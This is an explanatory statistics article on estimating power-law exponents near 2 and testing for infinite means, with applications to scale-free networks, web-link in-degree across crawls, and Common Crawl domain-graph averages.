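Taleb and Douady prove that the expected measured share is always below the true share and rises with sample size. The main step of the proof can be illustrated with two countries. The richest 1% of each country together make up 1% of the combined population, but the richest 1% of the combined population must own at least as much as they do. The top 1% of the combined population therefore holds at least as large a share as the average of the two national shares, weighted by each country's total wealth. For the same reason, a figure for all of Europe will tend to exceed the average of the figures for its countries, even if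 all of them have the same underlying distribution.

One suggested method is to estimate the exponent α first and then calculate the top share of wealth from the formula, instead of adding up the wealth of the richest people in the sample. This removes the dependence on the few largest observations, but uncertainty about α makes the share uncertain too. If α is equally likely to be 2.05 or 2.15, the top 1% is equally likely to hold 80% or 55% of the total.

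## How is the exponent estimated, and can data show that a mean is infinite?

Because the sample average is unreliable near α = 2, researchers usually estimate the exponent and infer from it whether the mean is finite. If the tail is a true power law, a simple formula gives a good estimate of α from a few hundred observations. It is much harder to establish that the tail is a power law, and that it continues as one beyond the largest observation.

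### Why fitting a straight line misleads

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so its exponent can be estimated by fitting a line to a histogram by least squares, but the result can be inaccurate. Newman applied this method to a million random numbers drawn from a power law with α = 2.5 and got an estimate of 2.26 ± 0.02, twelve standard errors below the true value.

The error can be large enough to make a finite mean look infinite. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5 and repeated the experiment 50 times. A line fitted to the whole histogram gave an average exponent of 1.59, and a line fitted to a histogram with bins that double in width gave 1.78. Both values imply an infinite mean, but the true mean is about 1.95.

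The trouble comes from the right-hand end of the histogram, where most bins are empty and most of the others contain a single observation. The fit leaves out the empty bins because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The bins with one observation form a flat row along the bottom of the plot, which makes the fitted line too shallow. Least squares also gives a bin with one observation the same weight as a bin with thousands. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, a line through only the first five points did give 2.50 on average, but in real data the smallest values often don't follow the power law.

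Clauset and colleagues add that the usual signs of a good fit can be misleading. The slope can be wrong even when its standard error is tiny, and a straight line can account for most of the variance in data that don't come from a power law.

### The maximum-likelihood formula

The method of maximum likelihood chooses the exponent under which the observed data are most probable. For n observations above a known x_min, the logarithm of their joint density is

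n ln((α − 1)/x_min) − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the estimate:

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

On Newman's million numbers, this gives 2.500 ± 0.002.

The estimated exponent α̂ is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of ln(x/x_min). It is 2 or less when that average is at least 1, which means that the geometric mean of the observations is at least e (about 2.72) times x_min.

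The average of ln(x/x_min) converges even when the average of x does not. If x follows a power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/(α − 1), which is finite for every α above 1. An observation a million times larger than x_min adds only 13.8 to the sum of logarithms. Because the mean and standard deviation are equal, the relative error of the average is 1/√n. The relative error of α̂ − 1 is the same, so the standard error of α̂ is (α − 1)/√n.

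The Hill estimator is nearly the same calculation. It takes the k largest observations and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the (k + 1)th largest. The result estimates the extreme value index ξ, which equals 1/(α − 1).

The continuous formula can be far off for whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues applied it to 10,000 whole numbers that started at 1 and had a true exponent of 2.5, and it gave 4.46. The exact discrete method, which maximizes the likelihood numerically, gave 2.49. A shortcut is to subtract one half from x_min in the continuous formula, which is accurate to about 1% if x_min is at least 6. Without the subtraction, x_min has to be about 100 for the same accuracy. Corral and colleagues simulated data that followed Zipf's law and found that treating the items' ranks as the random quantity did not reliably recover the exponent, so the fit should use their sizes.

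### Choosing where the tail begins

The formula needs a value for x_min. Setting it too low biases the estimated exponent because the fit includes data that don't follow the power law, while setting it too high increases the standard error because the fit leaves out data that do.

Clauset and colleagues choose x_min with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

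D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, for x ≥ x_min

S(x) is the cumulative distribution of the observations above x_min, and P(x) is that of the fitted power law. The procedure tries each candidate x_min, fits α to the data above it, calculates D and keeps the candidate with the smallest D. In tests on artificial data with a known x_min, the procedure worked well when the tail contained about a thousand observations or more.

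An older method is to plot the Hill estimate against k and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta settles at an exponent of about 1.85 when k covers the top 5% of fires. They also mention a plot for AT&T's share price that never settles. Voitalov and colleagues avoid judging by eye with a "double bootstrap", which resamples the data many times to find the k that minimises the expected error.

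### How much data separates an exponent from 2?

If the power law is exact and x_min is known, 2 lies more than two standard errors from the estimate when

n > 4 ((α − 1)/(α − 2))²

| True α | Observations needed above x_min |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 64 |
| 1.9 | 324 |
| 2.01 | 40,804 |
| 2.05 | 1,764 |
| 2.1 | 484 |
| 2.2 | 144 |
| 2.5 | 36 |

These numbers are small compared with the billions of observations that an average may need, but they count only observations in the tail, which may be a small part of the data. Clauset and colleagues used 580 of 19,447 places in their fit to American city sizes.

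In practice, errors in the model are usually larger than the standard error, partly because x_min is itself uncertain. To allow for this, Clauset and colleagues recommend drawing new data sets at random from the original one and choosing x_min again for each. For the network of connections between the Internet's large sub-networks, they report an exponent of 2.12 with an error of 0.09, while the formula gives an error of 0.04. For visits to websites, they report 1.81 with an error of 0.08, while the formula gives 0.004.

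Different analyses of the same data can also disagree by much more than their stated errors. Newman estimated exponents above 2 for word frequencies and website visits, and 1.94 for American family names. Clauset and colleagues fitted the same data sets, choosing x_min by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and got 1.95 for word frequencies, 1.81 for website visits and 2.5 for family names, so all three estimates moved to the other side of 2.

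More data do not necessarily remove this problem. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, analyses two mathematical models of networks whose degree distributions approach a power law only gradually. As the network grows, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule raises x_min, which reduces the bias but leaves a shrinking fraction of the nodes to fit. Wang proves that bias and random error then shrink at the same rate, n^(−1/(α + 1)) for a network of n nodes, so a confidence interval that ignores the bias is off-centre at every network size. At α = 2.1, halving the error takes almost nine times as many nodes, not the four times that the standard formula implies. Wang derives a correction that gives valid intervals, but only for a network known to have grown by one specific process.

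### Testing whether the tail is a power law

The maximum-likelihood formula returns an exponent for any data, including data from a completely different distribution. Clauset and colleagues therefore test the fit as well:

1. Fit α and x_min to the data and calculate the distance D.
2. Generate a large number of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resemble the real data below it.
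3. Fit each artificial data set from scratch and calculate its distance from its own best fit.
4. Take as the p-value the fraction of artificial data sets with a larger distance than the real one.

A p-value of 0.1 or less rules out the power law. About 2,500 artificial data sets make the p-value accurate to two decimal places. The refitting in step 3 is necessary because a curve fitted to data always lies closer to the data than the true distribution does. Goldstein and colleagues point out that researchers who used standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables ignored this and so rejected power laws too rarely.

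A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out the power law. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 observations each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three.

The last part of the method compares the power law with a rival distribution. Both are fitted to the same tail, and the one with the higher log-likelihood makes the data more probable. This comparison is called the likelihood-ratio test. A method by the economist Quang Vuong estimates whether the difference between the log-likelihoods is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive.

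Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The lognormal was a plausible alternative for all but one, the sizes of files requested over the web. For almost a dozen, the likelihood ratio clearly favoured a power law with an exponential upper cut-off, which has a finite mean.

Six of the 24 data sets had estimated exponents below 2, but none of the six excludes a finite mean. The goodness-of-fit test ruled out the power law for earthquake intensities and website visits. Solar flares had the highest possible p-value on this test, 1.00, but a power law with a cut-off fitted them significantly better. For wars and religious denominations, with 70 and 39 observations in the tail, a lognormal fitted about equally well. Of all 24 data sets, Clauset and colleagues rated the support for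 a power law "good" only for the word counts in *Moby Dick*, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.69.

### How a lognormal passes for an infinite-mean power law

The lognormal density is proportional to (1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. On logarithmic axes, its slope at any size corresponds to a local exponent of

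1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²

A power law has the same exponent at every size, while a lognormal's local exponent rises by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in size. If σ is 3, the rise is only about 0.26.

A lognormal with σ = 3 has a finite mean, 90 times its median. Applying the maximum-likelihood formula to its tail gives an exponent of 1.70 for the top 10% of observations, 1.98 for the top 1% and 2.20 for the top 0.1%. Anyone fitting the top 10% or the top 1% would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite. In principle, the steady rise in the exponent distinguishes the lognormal from a power law. But in a sample of 10,000, the standard error is 0.1 for the top 1% (100 observations) and about 0.4 for the top 0.1% (ten observations), which is larger than the rise from 1.98 to 2.20.

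Clauset and colleagues warn that two distributions can be indistinguishable over the observed range but give enormously different predictions beyond it. The mean of a heavy-tailed distribution is one such prediction. They suggest looking for other grounds for choosing between distributions, such as knowledge of the process that produced the data.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

The same difficulties underlie a long argument in network science about how many real networks are scale-free, meaning that their degrees follow a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Broido and Clauset applied the methods above to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and information systems. Many of these had directed links, several kinds of link or snapshots from different times, so Broido and Clauset split each one into simple graphs and discarded those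 that were too sparse or too dense, leaving 3,662 graphs.

They then sorted the data sets by strength of evidence. In 29%, at least half of the graphs passed the goodness-of-fit test. In 10%, at least half of the graphs also had 50 or more nodes in the tail, an exponent between 2 and 3 and no rival distribution that fitted better. Only 4% met the strictest standard, which applied these requirements to nearly all graphs, and 49% showed no evidence of a power law. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48% of the data sets and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest.

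These categories don't measure how common infinite-mean exponents are, because a graph with an exponent below 2 can't be in the two strongest. The median exponent was below 2 in 34% of the data sets, but most of these were networks of fungi or slime moulds, and few were plausible power laws.

Voitalov and colleagues objected that no real process produces a pure power law above a cut-off, so a test for one is bound to find few. Their looser definition requires only that the tail approach a power law, up to a slowly varying factor. They applied three estimators of the extreme value index ξ to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes. The Hill estimator works only for power-law tails, while the Moments and Kernel estimators also converge to the right value, zero or below, for many distributions with thinner tails. They counted a degree sequence as a power law if all three estimates of ξ were above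 1/4, or α below 5.

| | Broido and Clauset | Voitalov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 928 data sets, from hundreds to millions of nodes | 115, each with at least 1,000 nodes |
| What counts as a power law | a pure power law above x_min | any tail that approaches a power law |
| Evidence required | goodness-of-fit test, comparison with four rivals | three estimators agree that α is below 5 |
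| Main result | 4% meet the strictest standard, 49% show no evidence | 49% of undirected networks qualify |
| Networks with several degree sequences | a set share of the graphs must qualify | in-degree, out-degree or both in 82% of directed networks, both in 24% |

The two results are less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest, because the papers use very different standards. Pure power laws with exponents between 2 and 3 appear to be rare, while tails that look roughly like a power law over the observed range appear to be common. The cut-off of 5, which corresponds to ξ = 1/4, is generous, since a network with ξ just above 1/4 has a finite mean and variance. Voitalov and colleagues call it arbitrary. It also doesn't exclude every lognormal. The true ξ of a lognormal is 0, but the Hill estimate for the top 1% of the lognormal with σ = 3 is about 1.02, four times the cut-off.

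*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) describes two camps of researchers. One treats a scale-free network as an ideal that a growing network approaches, so a network could fail a statistical test today and pass it after growing further. The other is interested in finite networks as they are. Holme notes that the first view would require researchers to infer how a network grew and extrapolate to infinite size, which is impossible if nobody recorded its growth.

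*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) tries to test for scale-free structure without such records. It makes smaller versions of each network by picking nodes at random, then checks whether the degree distributions at different sizes obey the scaling relation that physicists use for finite systems near a phase transition. Many networks did, which the paper takes as support for scale-free structure.

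However, random selection can itself change the shape of a distribution. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) builds on an earlier proof that a randomly selected part of a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free, because only its far tail approaches a power law. The paper suggests that this may be why strict tests reject so many networks, since most network data are incomplete. It proposes a definition of scale-free that includes a deviation from the pure power law. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) likewise concludes that power laws are hard to distinguish from other heavy-tailed distributions, and harder still when the data are only a sample of the network.

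Wang (2026) refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Because degrees are whole numbers, many nodes can have exactly the degree at which the tail begins. Each of these tied nodes adds zero to the sum of logarithms and one to the count, which raises the estimated exponent. In 9.9% of the sequences, the estimate crossed 3 depending on how many tied nodes the fit included, so the data could not be used to determine whether the variance was finite. Switching between the continuous and discrete formulas, each with its own choice of x_min, moved the estimate across 3 in 10.6% of sequences.

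### Tests for a finite mean

The arguments over networks mostly concern the variance, but the mean raises the same problem. The average of a sample is always finite, so researchers look for indirect signs that the mean is infinite.

One sign of an infinite mean is that the largest observation's share of the total stays roughly constant as the sample grows, as it does when α is below 2. The share falls when α is above 2, but at α = 2.1 it falls only from about 9% in a typical sample of a thousand to about 3% in a typical sample of a million, and it varies a great deal between samples.

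Another common diagnostic is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which observations above a threshold v exceed it. For a power law with α above 2, the average excess is v/(α − 2), so the plot is a straight line. Chen and Wang warn that the plot fails when the mean is infinite, because the true average excess is then infinite at every threshold and the plot shows only chance features of the sample. They recommend estimating the tail directly, either with the Hill estimator or by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over a high threshold. The generalised Pareto family includes both power-law and thinner tails, and its mean is infinite when the shape parameter ξ is 1 or more.

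Broido and Clauset looked for divergence across networks of different sizes. If most networks had exponents between 2 and 3, the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree should grow strongly with the number of nodes. They found no such pattern in their 3,662 graphs, and some networks with a few hundred nodes had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. This is evidence against the claim that most networks have exponents in that range, but it can't settle the question for any single network. Broido and Clauset also say that no finite network can confirm a diverging moment.

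Voitalov and colleagues argue that no test could show that a mean is infinite. They give two artificial examples at the marginal exponent, α = 2. In the first, 99.98% of the values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the other 0.02% follow a power law with α = 2, so the mean is infinite. A sample needs about 5,000 values before it is likely to contain even one from the power law. In smaller samples, the Moments estimator gave a ξ of about −1, which is correct for a bounded distribution. The second example is a power law with α = 2 and an exponential cut-off at 500. Its mean is about 5.7, but samples of fewer than about 500 values look like samples from an infinite-mean power law.

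Plausible models can also produce data that are easily mistaken for a power law. Voitalov and colleagues cite a model of a growing network in which new nodes favour well-connected ones slightly more than in proportion to their degree. The network's degree distribution does not approach a power law as it grows, but for some settings the difference would become noticeable only at about 10^17 nodes.

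Any data set can support only a conditional claim, that the mean is infinite if the tail continues beyond the observed range with the same exponent. Suppose one draw in a trillion from a finite-mean distribution is replaced by a draw from a power law with α = 1.8. The mean becomes infinite, but a data set of a billion observations has only one chance in a thousand of containing such a draw. Conversely, cutting off an infinite-mean power law far above the largest observation makes its mean finite without changing the sample. Chen and Wang advise considering methods based on ordered observations, such as medians and other quantiles, whenever an infinite mean can't be excluded.

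## How close to 2 is the web's in-degree distribution?

The usual figure for the web's in-degree exponent is 2.1, which comes from crawls of the late 1990s. Later estimates range from 1.6 to 2.4, depending on which pages the crawler fetched, whether the researchers counted links between pages, hosts or domains, and where in the distribution the fit started. Most are above 2 and so imply a finite mean, but only two of the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test.

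### The early crawls

In 1999, Ravi Kumar and colleagues estimated the in-degree exponent from a 1997 crawl of about 40 million pages, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert estimated it from about 325,000 pages at the University of Notre Dame. Both groups got about 2.1. A year later, Broder and colleagues also got about 2.1 (Meusel and colleagues quote it as 2.09) from two larger AltaVista crawls, one of 203 million pages in May 1999 and one of 271 million in October. They used linear regression on a log-log plot of the number of pages with each in-degree. In-degree also followed a power law when they counted only links between different sites. They concluded that the structure of the web depended little on the crawl, provided it was large enough, although both of their crawls came from the same search engine.

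Linear regression can miss the true exponent by several tenths. Clauset and colleagues refitted in-degree data from the same group by maximum likelihood and got 2.336, with a standard error of 0.009. For a fixed lower cut-off, raising the exponent from 2.1 to 2.336 lowers the mean from 11 to about 4 times the cut-off. The new fit covers only the 28,986 pages with at least 3,684 incoming links, about 0.012% of the 241 million pages in the data. Even for these pages, their test rejected a pure power law, and a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted much better. The pure power law predicts about 13 pages with more than 1.2 million links, but the data contain none.

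The lowest estimates come from *Decoding the structure of the WWW* (Serrano, Maguitman and colleagues, 2006), which compared four crawls by two crawlers and fitted each by maximum likelihood. The exponents were 1.9 for a general crawl from 2001, 1.7 for the .uk domain in 2002, 2.2 for a general crawl from 2003 and 1.6 for the .it domain in 2004, each with an error of 0.1. Three of the four would give an infinite mean if the power law continued forever. But the fits cover only three to four orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, in the part of the tail that decides whether the mean is finite, the counts were too noisy for any formula to fit well. The exponents also range from 1.6 to 2.2, a spread much larger than the error, which Serrano and colleagues attribute to the choice of domain, the crawling strategy or both.

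### Larger crawls and stricter tests

In 2011, a group at Goethe University Frankfurt crawled 6.9 million domains, including the million with the most traffic. *A large-scale study of the World Wide Web* (Ludueña, Meixner and colleagues, 2018) treats each domain as a node and counts several links from one domain to another as one. On log-log axes, the tail probability of in-degree followed a line of slope −1.3 over about three orders of magnitude, which gives α = 2.3. Ludueña and colleagues note that this is close to the value at which the mean degree would diverge, but they did not test the fit.

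Meusel and colleagues analysed the 2012 Common Crawl data at the level of pages, hosts and domains. In the host graph, each host, such as en.wikipedia.org, is one node, and it links to another host if any of its pages links to any page there. The domain graph merges hosts in the same way into pay-level domains, the part of an address that a user registers and pays for, such as wikipedia.org.

The exponents were 2.24 for pages, 2.12 for hosts and 2.40 for domains. The test rejected the power law for pages and hosts, with p-values of 0, but not for domains, where the p-value of 0.43 was above the threshold of 0.1. However, the fitted tail for domains starts at 3,062 links and contains only about 6,400 of the 43 million domains (0.0148%). For pages, the plot of size against rank bends downwards, so the tail gets steeper further out, as a lognormal's would. Meusel and colleagues tried to compare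 the best lognormal with the best power law, but the calculation had not finished after seven days on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

Merging pages into domains does not always produce a power law. In *BUbiNG*, Boldi, Marino and colleagues (2016) describe a new crawler and three crawls made with it in 2014 and 2015, each with about a billion distinct pages. They applied the same test to the largest crawl of European Union sites and rejected the power law for both pages and domains (p < 0.00001). They do not report exponents.

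The domain-level result held up in a larger Common Crawl data set from May to July 2017, which had 1.3 billion hosts and 91 million domains. Funel (2018), in *Analysis of the Web Graph Aggregated by Host and Pay-Level Domain*, estimated an exponent of 2.193 for hosts and 2.21 for domains. The test rejected the power law for hosts but accepted it for domains, with a p-value of 0.69. The domain fit starts at 2,858 links and covers about 0.02% of domains. For domains, the power law fitted better than the exponential and the stretched exponential, but comparisons with the lognormal and with a power law with a cut-off were inconclusive.

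The largest in-degree is consistent with Funel's fit. A pure power law with α = 2.21 and about 18,000 domains in its tail should have a largest value of around 9.5 million, and the most-linked domain had 12.9 million links. But the law can't hold above 91 million, because a domain can receive at most one link from each other domain. In-degrees above that limit would contribute 11% of the tail's mean under the fitted law.

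| Source | Crawl and level | Nodes | Exponent | Fit starts at | Goodness-of-fit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broder and colleagues | 1999, pages | 203 and 271 million | 2.1 | – | none |
| Clauset and colleagues | 1990s, pages | 241 million | 2.336 | 3,684 | rejected |
| Serrano and colleagues | 2001, pages | 81 million | 1.9 | – | none |
| Serrano and colleagues | 2002, .uk pages | 19 million | 1.7 | – | none |
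| Serrano and colleagues | 2003, pages | 49 million | 2.2 | – | none |
| Serrano and colleagues | 2004, .it pages | 41 million | 1.6 | – | none |
| Ludueña and colleagues | 2011, domains | 6.9 million | 2.3 | – | none |
| Meusel and colleagues | 2012, pages | 3.56 billion | 2.24 | 1,129 | rejected |
| Meusel and colleagues | 2012, hosts | 101 million | 2.12 | 69 | rejected |
| Meusel and colleagues | 2012, domains | 43 million | 2.40 | 3,062 | passed, p = 0.43 |
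| Funel | 2017, hosts | 1.3 billion | 2.193 | 250 | rejected |
| Funel | 2017, domains | 91 million | 2.21 | 2,858 | passed, p = 0.69 |

The two fits that passed give exponents of 2.40 for 2012 and 2.21 for 2017, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.01, so chance can't explain the difference. The web may have changed in those five years, but the two graphs also include different kinds of domains. The 2012 graph contains only domains from which the crawler had fetched at least one page, whereas more than half the domains in the 2017 graph have no outgoing links, mostly because the crawler had found links to them but fetched none of their pages. Both exponents are more than 20 standard errors above 2, but the gap of 0.19 between them is a better measure of the uncertainty.

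### Spam, templates and page limits

Many links on the web don't reflect anyone's opinion of the page they point to. Site software typically puts the same menu on every page, so the front page of a site with a million pages gets about a million links from its own site. The 2012 crawl contained roughly a hundred million pages from YouTube. Meusel and colleagues found that the ten pages with the most links included YouTube's front page and six pages from its privacy, press and copyright sections.

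Boldi and colleagues conclude that the tail of the in-degree distribution mostly reflects how many pages of each site the crawler fetched. They limited the number of pages their crawler took from each host. In a crawl of the .uk domain with a limit of 10,000 pages per host, the plot of in-degree against rank had a sharp step at 10,000. A worldwide crawl with a limit of 100 had a step at 100. In the European crawl, no host reached the limit of ten million, and the plot had a visible bend but no step. The worldwide crawl, where links between hosts mattered more, had almost no bend, and Boldi and colleagues think its tail might be a power law.

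Counting links between hosts excludes the links within a site, but one owner can run many hosts. Nine of the ten hosts with the highest in-degrees in the European crawl were national versions of one radio site, such as www.radio.de and www.radio.fr, and each had links from about 139,000 hosts. Their in-degrees differ by less than 0.4%, so they are hardly nine independent observations. When Boldi and colleagues merged hosts into domains, all nine dropped out of the top ten, so most of those 139,000 hosts must have belonged to far fewer domains.

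Domains cost money, which makes this kind of inflation harder but doesn't prevent it. Broder and colleagues had found a bump in their distribution at an in-degree of 120, which they traced to one spammer whose pages all linked to each other. Every page in such a group has the same in-degree, so they all fall on one point of the plot. Meusel and colleagues found similar spikes in the domain graph, including one at about 3,000 links, where the domains they inspected belonged to spammers and to companies that resell domain names. Some ordinary businesses also link their domains to one another, such as a group of British job sites with a separate domain for each city. Ludueña and colleagues suspected link farms at around 1,000 links, meaning groups of sites set up to inflate each other's links.

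These spikes lie close to where the accepted power laws begin. Meusel and colleagues' fit starts at 3,062 links, next to the spike in their data, and Funel's starts at 2,858, inside a range of spikes from 2,000 to 6,000. The fitting procedure sets x_min at the starting point that gives the best fit, so spam may have affected where the tail seems to start. Funel points out that spikes alone do not rule out a power law, and Funel's fit passed the test despite them.

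Some sites are among the most linked for technical or legal reasons. The host gmpg.org, which publishes a vocabulary for describing relationships in web links, ranked third by in-degree in 2012. The government site miibeian.gov.cn, which every Chinese site must link to, was also in the top 20. Any model of how the web grows, such as one in which popular pages attract more links, has to treat such sites as exceptions or explain them some other way.

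### Can a crawl create a power law?

A crawler fetches a list of starting pages, then the pages they link to, and so on, in what is called a breadth-first search. Boldi and colleagues warn that this can produce an apparent power law of in-degree even in a regular graph, one in which every node has the same number of links. They cite a 2009 proof by Dimitris Achlioptas and colleagues about maps of the Internet made by tracing routes from a few starting points. Such a map includes only the links on those routes, so nodes near a starting point appear with nearly all their links and distant nodes with only one or two. As a result, the map shows a wide range of degrees that the real network doesn't have.

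Meusel and colleagues accept that, in principle, most of the heavy tails in web crawls could be artefacts of this kind, and think it is hard to predict when anyone will know. But the argument is weaker for the web than for route tracing. A crawler records every link on each page it fetches, including links to pages it has already found, so a page's observed in-degree counts every link from the fetched pages. Only a very uneven crawl could turn equal in-degrees into a range from one to several million.

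A crawl can still distort the distribution by missing pages. Suppose a crawler fetched a random tenth of the web's pages and found others only through links on the pages it fetched. It would have a one in ten chance of finding a page with one incoming link and would almost certainly find a page with 100, so the missing pages would be mostly those with few links. The crawl would record about a tenth of the links to each heavily linked page, which would shift a power-law tail to smaller sizes without changing its exponent. Real crawls start from popular sites and fetch more pages from large ones, and this non-random sampling can change the exponent as well. Serrano and colleagues suggested measuring these biases by simulating crawls of artificial networks, whose true structure is known.

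### The average number of links per page

The average in-degree of the page graph has grown a great deal. Broder and colleagues' crawls averaged 7.2 links per page in May 1999 (1,466 million links to 203 million pages) and 7.9 in October (2,130 million to 271 million). Serrano and colleagues' crawls averaged 9.3 in 2001 and 24.1 in 2003. Meusel and colleagues report 36.8 for 2012, 4.9 times the 7.5 they quote for Broder and colleagues' study.

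When a distribution has an infinite or barely finite mean, the sample average tends to rise with sample size, but this effect is too small to explain the increase here. The 2012 crawl had about 17 times as many pages as the one from May 1999. If in-degree followed a pure power law, that would typically raise the average by about 5% with α = 2.1 and by about 37% with α = 1.9. Meusel and colleagues suggest that content management systems, which tend to produce densely linked sites, caused much of the growth.

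Among web pages, the in-degree tail can't make the average diverge by itself, because average in-degree equals average out-degree and the number of links on a page has practical limits. Out-degree had a clear exponential cut-off in all four of Serrano and colleagues' crawls, and the largest out-degree in the 2012 page graph was about a thousandth of the largest in-degree. The exponent of 1.6 for the .it domain, where the average in-degree was 27.5, can therefore describe only a limited range of in-degrees.

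Domains have no such limit on outgoing links. In Funel's 2017 graph, one domain linked to 14.9 million others, more than the 12.9 million links the most popular domain received. A small group of domains that link to very many others can therefore greatly change the average number of links per domain.

### An unstable average in the domain graph

Common Crawl releases a new domain graph about once a month, each combining three months of crawls. Dividing links by domains gives the average in-degree. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reported 2.6 billion links among 209.5 million domains for May to July 2025, or 12.4 links per domain, which is close to the 11.8 in Funel's 2017 data. Four months later, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reported 6.6 billion links among 100.7 million domains, or 65.5 per domain. By the following summer, the average had fallen to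 23.7, with 2.8 billion links among 118.0 million domains (Common Crawl, *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026*, 2026).

The graphs in between show how the average changed. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs July, August, and September 2025* (2025) gives the figures for those months, and *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) gives those for the winter.

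| Crawls | Links | Domains | Links per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | 2.6 billion | 209.5 million | 12.4 |
| July–September 2025 | 5.4 billion | 184.6 million | 29.3 |
| August–October 2025 | 6.0 billion | 97.7 million | 61.4 |
| September–November 2025 | 6.6 billion | 100.7 million | 65.5 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 5.4 billion | 134.2 million | 40.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 3.9 billion | 121.1 million | 32.2 |
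| May–July 2026 | 2.8 billion | 118.0 million | 23.7 |

Changes in crawling or processing probably explain much of this. The graphs for July to September and August to October 2025 share two of their three crawls, but when October's crawl replaced July's, Common Crawl's count of domains fell by almost half while its count of links rose. The web can't have lost half its domains in a month. The crawler fetched pages from about as many registered domains in November (36.8 million) as in July (39 million), so the domains that disappeared were probably known to it only from links. Such domains count as nodes but have no outgoing links in the data, so they lower the average number of links per domain.

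Leaving out domains without outgoing links makes the divisor much steadier. There were 46.2 million domains with outgoing links in July to September 2025, 43.6 million in April to June 2026 and 43.5 million in May to July 2026. Their average number of outgoing links still fell from 117 to 89 and then to 64, so the number of links was changing too. One documented change to the crawl, a higher limit on the length of archived pages, took effect in March 2025, too early to explain the jump in the second half of that year.

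Common Crawl's graphs include links to images, scripts and fonts, while Meusel and colleagues counted only ordinary links and a few related types. Their 2012 average of 14.5 links per domain is therefore not strictly comparable with the recent figures.

When a distribution has an infinite mean, a single enormous value can make the average jump. The swings here don't have that form either. In the autumn 2025 graph, a domain could have at most 100.7 million incoming links, one from every other domain, which is 1.5% of the total. That graph had 4 billion more links than the summer one, and it would take at least 40 domains with the maximum number of links to receive that many.

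A link farm could add links much more easily, since 63,000 domains that all linked to one another would create about 4 billion links while making up only 0.06% of the graph. The totals show that the average can change fivefold within months while the number of domains the crawler visits stays about the same, so the average is a poor measure of how many links a typical domain has. They don't show whether a link farm caused the change, and they are not evidence that the underlying mean is infinite.

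## Which other networks and popularity data lie near the threshold?

Many other counts have fitted exponents as close to 2 as those of web links. Clauset and colleagues analysed 24 data sets with a single method, so the results are easy to compare. The table lists six data sets with exponents near 2 and, for contrast, two with exponents well above it.

| Data set | Observations | Above x_min | Exponent | Goodness-of-fit p | Support for a power law |
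|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of each word in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 1.95 ± 0.02 | 0.49 | good |
| Telephone calls received | 51,360,423 | 102,592 | 2.09 ± 0.01 | 0.63 | with cut-off |
| Connections of Internet domains | 22,688 | 770 | 2.12 ± 0.09 | 0.29 | with cut-off |
| Visits to websites | 119,724 | 50,981 | 1.81 ± 0.08 | 0.00 | with cut-off |
| Followers of religions | 103 | 39 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 0.42 | moderate |
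| Solar flare intensity | 12,773 | 1,711 | 1.79 ± 0.02 | 1.00 | with cut-off |
| Citations of papers | 415,229 | 3,455 | 3.16 ± 0.06 | 0.20 | moderate |
| Sales of bestselling books | 633 | 139 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 0.66 | moderate |

The calls are those AT&T long-distance customers received in one day, and the visits are those America Online users made in one day. An Internet domain here is an autonomous system, a large group of addresses with its own internal routing. "Moderate" means the power law fits but other distributions fit about as well. "With cut-off" means a power law with an exponential upper cut-off fits clearly better than a pure one.

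The telephone call data pass the goodness-of-fit test for a pure power law, but a lognormal fits them significantly better. With over 100,000 customers in the tail, the standard error is small enough to put the exponent clearly above 2, but that estimate assumes the pure power law, which is the wrong model.

Word frequencies have the strongest support, but the largest counts depend on what qualifies as a word. In most texts the few most common words occur less often than Zipf's law predicts, and linguists usually add a correction named after Benoit Mandelbrot. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (Stanisz, Drożdż and Kwapień, 2024) shows that counting punctuation marks along with words largely restores the law. The most common words make up the far tail, so counting punctuation changes the evidence there.

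### Why a new fit can cross the threshold

Newman had earlier fitted several of the same data sets, with different lower cut-offs.

| Data set | x_min, Newman | Exponent, Newman | x_min, Clauset and colleagues | Exponent, Clauset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to websites | 1 | 2.40 | 2 | 1.81 |
| Word frequencies | 1 | 2.20 | 7 | 1.95 |
| American family names | 10,000 | 1.94 | 111,920 | 2.5 |
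| Telephone calls | 10 | 2.22 | 120 | 2.09 |
| Solar flares | 200 | 1.83 | 323 | 1.79 |

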